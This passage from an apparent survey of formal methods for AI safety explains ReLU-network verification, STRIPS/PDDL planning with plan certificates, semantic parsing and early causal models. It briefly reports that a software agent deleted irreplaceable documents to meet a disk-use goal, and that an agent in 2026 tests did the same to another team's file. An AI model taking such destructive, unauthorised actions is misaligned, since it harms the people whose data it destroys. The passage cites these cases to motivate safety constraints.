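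Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0, and when x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0. In both cases the output lies in [0, 1], which is the exact answer. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid most of the splitting. Their program searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the desired property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, by giving each neuron separate variables for its values before and after the ReLU. These values may temporarily not satisfy the ReLU function, and the algorithm corrects them as it runs.

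Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-neuron network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, which forces h₁ up to 0.5. Because h₁ no longer matches its value before the ReLU, the algorithm raises that value to 0.5 too, which forces x to 0.5. All the constraints are now satisfied, so the algorithm has found a suitable input, x = 0.5, without splitting any neuron into active and inactive cases. On larger networks, it splits a neuron this way only after repeated repairs have failed.

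They tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had been choosing the advice with a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

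Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, for 41 networks. This took about 110 hours in total, and they ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice, and they planned to fix this by retraining.

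One property failed because of a problem with the specification. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers later decided that the violations were acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice.

These results are slightly weaker than the proofs for seL4. Reluplex is sound as a mathematical procedure, but its implementation used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but say that monitoring them does not guarantee soundness.

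### Why the problem is hard in general

Reluplex can be slow, and better engineering will not entirely fix this. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem it solves, deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

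Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether that clause holds:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. A fast way to decide whether the network can output n would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. (An extra piece of network deals with inputs between 0 and 1.) So unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every such question in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The theorem is about the worst case, and the aircraft networks show that useful cases can be much easier.

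### What nobody could write down

Reluplex checks properties that can be written as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. One example is "If the distance is in this range and the angle in that one, this output must not have the lowest score." Another is local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex found another input within δ = 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and proved that there was none within δ = 0.025.

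Local robustness is appealing because nobody has to define what the label means. But this also limits the guarantee, since a network that labelled every picture a cat would be perfectly robust. The definition also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Katz and colleagues could prove a version for all inputs at once, but only on small networks.

The property "is harmless" does not fit the form, because harm happens to people outside the network and depends on what they do with its output. Even for ACAS Xu, a proof about the advice does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. That would also require a model of how aircraft move and respond, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work of that kind. For a system that answers questions in ordinary language, somebody would have to specify in numbers which of all possible texts are harmful, to whom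 and in what circumstances. Developers often train a network because they cannot write down what they want. ACAS Xu was unusually favourable because the engineers already had a table of the right answers.

### Priced out, with one problem that money does not solve

Formal verification took too much labour to be practical for ordinary programs. seL4 and CompCert showed that people could verify working systems, which De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible, and Csmith showed that the proofs made software more reliable. But the seL4 proof took about nine times as much labour as the kernel itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need only 6 person-years of proof, since about 9 of the original 20 had gone into tools and general research. That much work is reasonable for a small component on which everything else depends, but far too much for a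 payroll system that changes every month. AI systems that write proofs are now reducing the labour required.

The Reluplex results don't refute the claim that people can prove useful properties of a neural network, and researchers are still extending the method, for example to image-processing networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). For neural networks, human labour was a smaller obstacle than two others: the proofs needed too much computing time, and there was no specification to prove for most of what people want from a large model. Faster computers and more efficient proof methods reduce the computing time, but somebody still has to write the specification.

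## 1971–2022: planning with explicit models of actions

Symbolic planning starts from a description of the available actions. A general program called a planner then works out which actions to take and in what order. The same planner can route parcels, run lifts or point a spacecraft's camera, because only the description changes from job to job.

### STRIPS and the facts that stay the same

The program that set the pattern was STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, designed for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. It represents a state of the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, an add list of facts that it makes true, and a delete list of facts that it may make false. A goal is a condition that the final state has to satisfy. In the simplified version that most later planners use, an action turns a state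 s into

s′ = (s \ delete list) ∪ add list

so the planner removes the deleted facts and then puts in the new ones.

The two lists dealt with the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note also called *STRIPS*, describe a system by Cordell Green that expressed actions entirely in logic. Green's system needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. After each move, the system might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. STRIPS lists only what changes and assumes that the rest stays the same. This greatly reduced the computation needed for search and kept descriptions short. But if the person describing an action forgets a side effect, the planner will assume there isn't one.

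The convention lasted. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research concentrated for many years on this simple formulation.

### The approval rule as a precondition

Planning researchers now write their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the kinds of objects, the possible facts and the actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. For the office where every client file needs a partner's approval, the actions might look like this:

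```
(:action update
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :effect (and (current ?f) (not (approved ?f))))

(:action approve
  :parameters (?p - partner ?f - file)
  :precondition (in-office ?p)
  :effect (approved ?f))

(:action send
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :precondition (and (current ?f) (approved ?f))
  :effect (sent ?f))
```

A plan is valid only if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed, so no valid plan can send a file that lacks approval. The agent also can't rewrite an approved draft and send it without new approval, because the delete effect in "update" cancels the approval whenever the file changes, and only a partner's "approve" step can restore it.

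A rule written as a precondition works only if someone adds it to every action it concerns. Pasting a file into a chat message got around the logical formula for this rule, and it would get around the model too if the pasting action lacked the precondition. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed stating such a rule once and having the planner check it against the effects of every action it considers. They had real agents in mind, and in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) they described a working program that used mail, file transfer and file commands on its own.

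In one of their examples, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents. An agent in Gray Swan's 2026 tests did much the same to another team's file. Under Weld and Etzioni's scheme, the user would add a constraint against deleting files that have no copy on tape. The planner must archive the file first or find another way to free the space, and if it can do neither, the agent refuses the order. A weaker kind of constraint requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, for example by compressing the files it has opened, unless this conflicts with the user's goal. Weld and Etzioni offered the scheme as an illustration and left open how to define harm in general.

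### Searching by ignoring what actions undo

With 50 facts that can each be true or false, there are about a quadrillion possible states, so a planner can't examine them all. A planner that uses heuristic search first explores the states that seem closest to the goal, so it needs an estimate of how many steps remain. It can compute this estimate from the action descriptions alone by pretending that no action has delete effects. Once a fact becomes true, it then stays true, which makes the problem much easier.

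Suppose a partner is in the office and has approved a report, but its figures are out of date. The goal is to send it. Without delete effects, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At the start, the report has approval but is not current.
2. "Update" makes it current, and the approval stays because the planner is ignoring deletions.
3. Both preconditions of "send" now hold, so the report can go out.

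The estimate is 2 steps, but the real answer is 3, because updating the report cancels the approval and a partner has to approve it again. The estimate omits this second approval, which is the step the rule exists to enforce. This is harmless because the planner uses the simplified problem only to decide where to search, and builds the actual plan from the full actions.

The shortest plan for the simplified problem is never longer than the shortest real plan, since any real plan also works when nothing gets deleted. But finding that shortest simplified plan can take very long. FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, instead counts the steps in a simplified plan that it can find quickly, which may not be the shortest. Malte Helmert's Fast Downward (2006) rewrites the facts as variables with several values, such as a truck's location, and uses the dependencies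 between these variables. LAMA (2010), by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, builds on Fast Downward and combines FF's estimate with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the example, the report being current is a landmark.

### The theoretical limit and what planners managed anyway

In the 1990s Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers think such problems are harder than the NP-complete ones that arise in checking neural networks. One reason is that even the shortest plan can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs fits in a short PDDL file, but solving it takes 1,048,575 moves.

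Many tasks that people care about are much easier than the worst case. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Some of the tasks involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each planner had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task. LAMA solved 204 tasks, and two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition solved 227 and 234, typically within seconds. The best language model now does slightly better on the same set.

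The results varied a lot by domain. LAMA solved all 45 tasks about running lifts but only 10 of the 45 in which robots paint a floor. A robot can't stand on a painted tile, so it can block its own way by painting tiles in the wrong order. A heuristic that ignores delete effects doesn't detect this problem.

### Checks before anything happens

A plan is a complete list of steps that people and programs can examine before anyone carries it out. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), users of an optimal planner have to trust that its plans work, that no better plan exists, and that a task has no solution when the planner reports none. Separate programs can now check all three claims.

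The first check is routine. A plan validator such as VAL starts from the initial state and applies the steps one at a time. Given the faulty two-step plan from the simplified problem, it would proceed like this:

| Step | Facts the step needs | Facts about the report at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | None | Approved | Allowed; the report is now current but no longer approved |
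| Send | Current, approved | Current | Rejected, because the approval is missing |

The validator works equally well on plans from FF, a new employee or a language model, because its check doesn't depend on how the plan was made.

A report that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan, because there is nothing to run. At the first competition for proving tasks unsolvable, the organisers disqualified planners from a domain for a false report, to discourage guessing. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) introduced a better method, in which the planner supplies a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no goal state, and cannot be left by any action. Such a set exists exactly when the task has no solution.

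Suppose the report is current but unapproved, and every partner has gone home. Take the set of all states in which no partner is in the office and the report is neither approved nor sent. The initial state is in this set, and no state in the set meets the goal. "Update" leaves the state inside the set, "approve" needs a partner in the office, and "send" needs an approval, so no sequence of actions can send the report. This is the same argument as for Hoare's loop invariant, with actions in place of passes through the loop. In large tasks the hard part is describing the set compactly, and Eriksson and colleagues identified types of formula that a program can check efficiently.

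This kind of certificate seems especially valuable for safety, because a supervisor can enter an unacceptable outcome as the goal and ask for proof that the agent's actions cannot bring it about. The proof covers every plan the agent might make, as long as the model includes everything the agent can do.

Later work produced proofs that a plan is optimal, meaning that no cheaper plan exists. In *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) found that these proofs took a lot of computation but were feasible, and confirmed that all the plans they tested were optimal. Dold and colleagues use an idea similar to the set of states but also track costs. For the out-of-date report, with each step costing 1, the proof would show that getting a current report costs at least 1, a current and approved one at least 2, and a sent one at least 3. Language models did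 much of the work on *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, a formal proof in the proof assistant Isabelle that these certificates are sound.

### A planner in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Controllers usually send a spacecraft detailed, timed lists of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that controllers could instead give Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. Its planner used a model of the spacecraft to work out what else had to happen. For instance, the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner scheduled a turn. A second component, the executive, broke the plan into commands and ran several tasks at once. A third diagnosed faults.

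Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified version of the software can reach. This includes every order in which parallel tasks can interrupt each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the group took about 12 person-weeks to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds.

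It found five errors, which the developers thought testing would probably have missed. One was in a routine that checked for new events and, if there were none, paused until the next one. If an event arrived between the check and the pause, the routine missed it.

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. Early the next day, controllers noticed that it had not shut off the engine as planned. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same mistake, a gap between a check and a pause, in a part of the executive written after the 1997 analysis. The problem had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system-level testing because it depended on very unlikely timing.

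*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the recovery. The team found the fault within the day and wrote a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough. A new six-hour scenario ran that Friday without the correction. The experiment had met about 70% of its objectives before the fault and now met the rest, although a lost sensor message caused an error in Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state, which luckily did no harm.

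A plan validator would not have prevented the deadlock, because the fault was in the software that carried out the plan. In the months before the flight, the planner had also sometimes run out of time while searching for a plan. Testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, when it could take over an hour, and managers had squeezed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. The team redesigned the scenario and calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so they prepared a procedure for that case.

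### Why attention moved to learned policies

A learned policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in an agent's observations and returns an action. Developers train it on examples or by trial and error, so nobody has to write down what each action does. Writing that down takes a lot of work. About 45% of the problem reports on Remote Agent's planner were about the model of the spacecraft, and Bernard and colleagues note that every new mission would need new models.

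The models also leave things out. Classical planning normally assumes, as Weld and Etzioni point out, that the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds in an office. In the PDDL model above, a partner who is in the office always approves, and no colleague ever edits the file. Researchers have developed planning methods for chance and hidden facts, but these require more detailed models and more computation. An alternative that takes less computation is to plan as if nothing will go wrong and replan when something does. FF-Replan, a program that did this, won the probabilistic planning competition in 2004. It probably won because the competition's tasks left room to recover from mistakes, whereas replanning can't undo sending a confidential file to the wrong client.

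Popular benchmarks then changed researchers' goals. From 2013, many researchers trained agents on Atari games, where the agent received the pixels on the screen and a score. A PDDL planner can't start on such a task until somebody turns the pixels into facts. The success of neural networks on these games was strong evidence that they could learn to perceive and act together, which planners could not do. But it didn't show that planners choose actions badly once they have the facts. In 2015 Nir Lipovetzky, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner let a planner try out moves in the game's emulator and read its memory instead of the screen, and it played many of the games well. This wasn't a fair comparison either, because learned policies couldn't try a move before making it.

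AI systems continued to plan in the broad sense of looking ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) searched through possible moves using the exact rules of chess and Go. Its successor MuZero (2019) searched using a model of each game that it had learned, but that model consists of numbers that people can't read as facts and actions. Language-model agents later went through a similar change. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how early agents often passed problems to an external PDDL planner, while newer ones learn to plan within the language model itself. It describes the older designs as modular and somewhat interpretable, but rigid and brittle.

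Models of actions take a lot of work to write, and a wrong model can do damage. These limits of symbolic planning would remain on any benchmark, and they made it largely impractical in messy settings. Its poor results on games played from pixels have more to do with the tests, which didn't give planners the facts they need. The tests also didn't measure whether people could inspect a plan in advance, or whether there was a proof that the agent could never reach a forbidden state, so they don't show that learned policies were better than planners in either respect.

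## 1972–2022: turning sentences into logical forms

A planner needs its goal in a formal notation, but people usually say what they want in ordinary sentences. Semantic parsing turns these sentences into logical forms, which a computer can run, most often as queries to a database. A person can also read a logical form to see how the system interpreted the sentence.

### LUNAR and the Moon rocks

LUNAR was a well-known early system that answered geologists' questions about the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back. William Woods and colleagues built it for NASA to query a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. Woods (1978) explains in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that a geologist should be able to ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database called those rocks "TYPEAS".

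A grammar of English turned each question into a syntax tree, a set of rules turned the tree into a logical form, and a third component ran the logical form against the database. A request for the samples that contain silicon became:

```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
    (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The computer goes through the samples one at a time, checks each for silicon, and prints the names of those that contain it.

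The logical form can reveal a misunderstanding that is hard to notice in the answer. LUNAR's rules correctly interpreted "List the samples that contain every major element" as a request for the samples that have all the major elements. A careless set of rules could instead take each element in turn and list the samples that contain it. A geologist might not notice the mistake, because both versions print a list of sample names. The mistake is plain in the logical form, where "for every major element" comes outside the description of the samples instead of inside it.

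At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in its dictionary, and on 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. The users had no instructions about phrasing, but they asked only about the contents of the database, and the figures exclude comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. It was never fully tested in everyday use. According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, the project's final report also ruled out questions that call for judgement, such as whether the Moon has a hot core.

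### Building a formula word by word

Combinatory categorial grammar, which the linguist Mark Steedman developed, puts most of the information into the dictionary. Each word has a meaning and a category, which determines what it can combine with. The basic categories are N for a noun, NP for a phrase that names something, and S for a sentence. An expression of category A/B needs a B on its right to form an A, and one of category A\B needs a B on its left.

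The meanings are functions in lambda notation. For example, λx.state(x) takes a thing x and returns "true" if x is a state. The phrase "states that border Texas" needs four entries:

| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| states | N | λx.state(x) |
| that | (N\N)/(S\NP) | λg.λf.λx.f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy.borders(y, x) |
| Texas | NP | texas |

The sign ∧ means "and". At each step, one expression takes its neighbour as input:

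1. "Border" needs an NP on its right and finds "Texas". Putting texas in place of x gives λy.borders(y, texas), with category S\NP. This would be a sentence if it had a subject on its left.
2. "That" needs an S\NP on its right and finds "border Texas". Using this as g gives λf.λx.f(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), with category N\N, so it now needs a noun on its left.
3. The noun is "states". Using its meaning as f gives λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), with category N.

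The resulting formula is true of anything that is a state and borders Texas. Running it on a database of US geography returns Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Every part of the formula comes from a particular word, so someone who finds a mistake can trace it to a dictionary entry. For instance, if the entry for "run through" had its two inputs in the wrong order, the system would look for states that run through rivers. Correcting that entry would fix the error in every question that uses the phrase.

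### Learning the dictionary from examples

Writing the dictionary takes a specialist, and each new subject needs new entries. In the 1990s researchers began training parsers on examples, and many tested them on GeoQuery, a collection of US geography questions that grew to 880. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's CHILL (1996) learned to parse but needed a ready-made dictionary of word meanings. COCKTAIL, by Lappoon Tang and Mooney (2001), did much better but still needed one.

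In *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (2005), Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned most of the dictionary as well. The training data paired each question with its logical form but did not show which word meant what. The program therefore proposed entries by pairing every sequence of words in the question with every piece of meaning it could extract from the logical form. From "Utah borders Idaho" it would propose the right entry for "borders", but also one in which "borders" is a name for Idaho. It proposed about 394 entries per geography question and kept about 5, the ones used in the most probable derivations of the correct logical form.

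To choose between derivations, the parser used a log-linear model:

P(L, T | S) = exp(θ · f(L, T, S)) / Σ exp(θ · f(L′, T′, S))

Here S is the sentence, L is a logical form, and T is the derivation that leads to it. The list f gives the number of times the derivation uses each dictionary entry, and θ holds a weight for each entry. The sum covers every derivation the grammar allows for the sentence. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct logical forms more probable.

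Suppose "New York" can mean the city, with weight 1.0, or the state, with weight 0.2, and the derivations are otherwise the same. The city then gets a probability of e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.2), or about 69%. Because this model counts only dictionary entries, it favours the city whenever both meanings fit the grammar, whatever the rest of the question is about.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

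Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their parser on 600 geography questions and tested it on the other 280. Precision, the share of parsed questions for which the logical form was entirely correct, was 96.25%. Recall, the share of all questions for which it was correct, was 79.29%. COCKTAIL had a precision of 89.92% and a recall of 79.40%. These figures imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

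| Parser | Correct | Wrong | No logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zettlemoyer and Collins | 79 | 3 | 18 |
| COCKTAIL | 79 | 9 | 12 |

The comparison is inexact because the researchers divided the data differently and COCKTAIL had its ready-made dictionary. But the two parsers look equally good on recall alone, even though one gave about three times as many wrong answers. Most users would prefer no answer to a wrong one, since they can then rephrase the question or look the answer up.

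The newer parser returned nothing when its grammar offered no derivation. For example, it could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because no entry allowed "run" to connect with "through" at the front of the sentence. This kind of failure is useful, but the user got no warning when the grammar offered a wrong derivation.

### Learning from answers, then without a grammar

Logical forms for training are expensive because the people who write them have to know the notation. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, trained a parser from questions and their answers alone. Such a parser tries many logical forms, and training favours those that return the right answer. Freebase was a huge database of general facts, so the main difficulty was the number of relations a question might refer to. The researchers narrowed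 these down with a rough mapping from phrases to relations, built with the help of a large text collection. On an earlier dataset, their parser beat the best previous one even though it trained without logical forms.

Questions about the world at large were still much harder than questions about US geography. On the WebQuestions benchmark, the 2013 parser scored 36.4 and a 2015 system scored 52.5, according to the leaderboard *Web Questions*.

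An answer is also weaker evidence of a question's meaning than a logical form is. Suppose a training question is "What is the largest state?" and its answer is Alaska. A formula for the northernmost state also returns Alaska, so training could reward it just as much as the correct one. Only someone who read the formula would see the mistake.

From 2016, Li Dong, Mirella Lapata and others treated semantic parsing as translation. A neural network took in the question and generated the logical form one symbol at a time, without a hand-written grammar or dictionary. These networks did about as well on GeoQuery as the best earlier parsers and took less work to adapt to a new subject. People could still read the logical form, but they could no longer trace each part to a dictionary entry. The basic design also produced an output for every question, so users no longer had failed parses to warn them.

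### The English Resource Grammar and sentences with two meanings

Other researchers kept writing grammars by hand, aiming to cover all of English. One of these, the English Resource Grammar, dates from the mid-1990s. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) reports that it has 45,000 hand-made dictionary entries and rules for 300 constructions. The grammar produced an analysis, though not necessarily the right one, for 95.9% of 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For sentences of 46 to 50 words, the figure fell to 77%. After thirty years, the grammar still could not handle "Nobody move" or "The harder the task, the more she relished it".

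Its treatment of ambiguity is especially relevant to writing specifications. The office rule "every client file needs a partner's approval" has two readings:

∀f [ File(f) → ∃p ( Partner(p) ∧ Approves(p, f) ) ]

∃p [ Partner(p) ∧ ∀f ( File(f) → Approves(p, f) ) ]

The first formula requires a partner to approve each file, but different partners may approve different files. The second requires one partner to approve all of them. The formulas differ in scope, meaning which of "every" and "a" governs the other. The firm almost certainly means the first. A mail gate that enforced the second would never release an unapproved file, but it would hold up approved ones whenever two partners had split the approvals between them.

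The grammar does not have to choose. It uses a notation that Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005) describe in *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, which breaks the meaning into labelled pieces and leaves some of the connections open. With the rule simplified to "a partner approves every file", the pieces are:

```
h1: every(f, h2, h3)     h2: file(f)
h4: some(p, h5, h6)      h5: partner(p)
h7: approves(p, f)
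```

The labels h3 and h6 mark gaps. Filling h3 with the piece h4 and h6 with the piece h7 puts "some partner" inside "every file", which gives the first reading. Filling h6 with h1 and h3 with h7 gives the second. No other filling produces a proper formula.

Copestake and colleagues point out that scope is very hard to resolve and often doesn't matter, for example in translation, where the other language usually allows the same ambiguity. Listing all the readings can also be impractical. Pinkal and Koller's lecture notes *Semantic Theory* (2005) mention a sentence to which the English Resource Grammar assigns 2.4 trillion scope readings.

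A program that enforces a rule has to choose one reading. When nothing else settled the choice, LUNAR took words like "every" and "some" in the order they appeared. Under that method, "every client file needs a partner's approval" lets different partners approve different files, while "a partner must approve every client file" requires one partner to approve them all, although a firm might use the two sentences interchangeably. Woods also designed a way for LUNAR to ask users which meaning they intended when its rules produced two, but the demonstration version used the likelier one. Asking seems much better for a safety rule, because the author can correct a misreading before the system acts on it. Clark and Katz's *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses the grammar's readings to check formulas written by language models.

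### Answers without a logical form

Large language models made the intermediate formula unnecessary for many tasks. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that these models perform well without any formal representation. When a task requires intermediate steps, a model can write them in ordinary language. These models can also attempt the questions that LUNAR's builders had ruled out and questions for which no suitable database exists.

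Earlier studies had found that representations of meaning helped smaller models that researchers trained to use them. Jin and colleagues tested whether they also help a large model that has had no such training. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of the people, things and events it mentions and the relations between them. A separate parser produced the graphs, and the researchers added them to the prompt alongside the original text. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

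| Task | Score with text only | Change with the graph added |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 |
| Identifying logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 |
| Extracting events from biomedical text | 39.65 | −3.87 |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 |

The average changes were small, but the effects on individual examples were larger. In the paraphrase task, the graph improved 16% of the answers and made 20% worse. Some of the harm came from the graphs themselves. For example, the correct paraphrase of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" is "Her final performance disappointed her fans", but the graph of the original sentence more closely resembles the one for "Her bird song disappointed her fans".

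GPT-4 also had trouble using what it found in the graphs. Jin and colleagues checked 50 paraphrase examples by hand and found that GPT-4 listed the similarities and differences between graphs almost perfectly, but its final judgement was consistent with that list only 80% of the time.

An, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with GPT-3.5 on seven language-understanding tasks. Adding a semantic parse to the prompt lowered four scores and raised three. The largest drop, 11.3 points, was on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. This is weaker evidence against formal representations, because the model wrote the parses itself and the researchers didn't specify what kind to write. Telling the model to use semantic parsing, without giving it a parse, raised the average score from 75.4 to 77.3. That doesn't show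 that the model parsed anything internally, since rewording a prompt can change scores for other reasons.

### What the prompting experiments left out

Both experiments gave the model the representation along with the original sentence. In LUNAR the logical form was the program that produced the answer, so a geologist who read it knew what the computer had done. Reading a graph in a prompt doesn't reliably show what the model did, because the model can ignore the graph or contradict it, as GPT-4 sometimes did. Neither experiment measured whether people catch more misunderstandings when they can read a logical form, or whether a system that sometimes returns nothing makes fewer harmful mistakes. Abstract Meaning Representation doesn't normally record scope, so Jin and colleagues' results provide little evidence about formulas that distinguish one partner from many.

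Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one representation and one style of prompt, and that a model trained to use the graphs might do better. Such training would need many more graphs, which are expensive because annotators need linguistic expertise. Coppola (2026) argues in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* that the formal approach ended because annotation was expensive, not because the representations were faulty, and that language models can now do the annotating. Cost was clearly a large part of the reason, but the swan song example shows that the representation also had a fault. Coppola tested the proposed grammar on only 33 sentences, all with their ambiguities already resolved.

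The one task on which the graphs helped GPT-4 was turning questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. This is a form of semantic parsing, and language models now do much of the work that LUNAR did. Users can still ask to see the query, but this helps only if they read it and understand SQL, because a query for the wrong thing can run without errors and return a plausible table.

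## 1985–2022: models of cause and effect

A database query can return exactly what its user asked for and still lead to a bad decision. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Of their 1,052 patients, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery. Success meant that after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. Keyhole surgery had the higher success rate, but *Confounding*, a post on the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou's website, splits the results by the size of the stones:

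| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had better results for both small and large stones but worse results overall, because doctors mostly used it for large stones, which are harder to treat. The numbers alone don't show whether a patient choosing an operation should rely on the results for each stone size or the overall results. Causal modelling determines this by using a diagram of what affects what.

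### Bayesian networks

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Bayesian networks in 1985. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows into it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete case:

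P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In the kidney stone example, one arrow runs from stone size to treatment, and two more run from size and treatment to the result. The probability that a patient has small stones, gets open surgery and recovers is then 357/700 × 87/357 × 81/87, or about 12%.

A full probability table for thirty yes-or-no variables needs about a billion numbers, but one of these networks needs at most 240 if no variable has more than three parents. The networks also handle overlapping evidence, which MYCIN's certainty factors counted twice. If two symptoms have the same cause, both arrows start from the same node, so the calculation doesn't treat the symptoms as independent evidence.

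The arrows do not have to stand for causes. A network with an arrow from treatment to stone size would reproduce the 700 records just as well, although treatment cannot affect how big the stones were beforehand. The arrow's direction matters a lot to someone who wants to change the treatment, but not to someone who only wants to predict results.

### Seeing, acting and imagining

In a structural causal model, arrows run from causes to their effects. Each variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors, which lie outside the model and have their own probabilities. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. The modeller represents this by replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl's notation for setting X to x is do(x). Researchers now also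 intervene on the internal values of trained neural networks.

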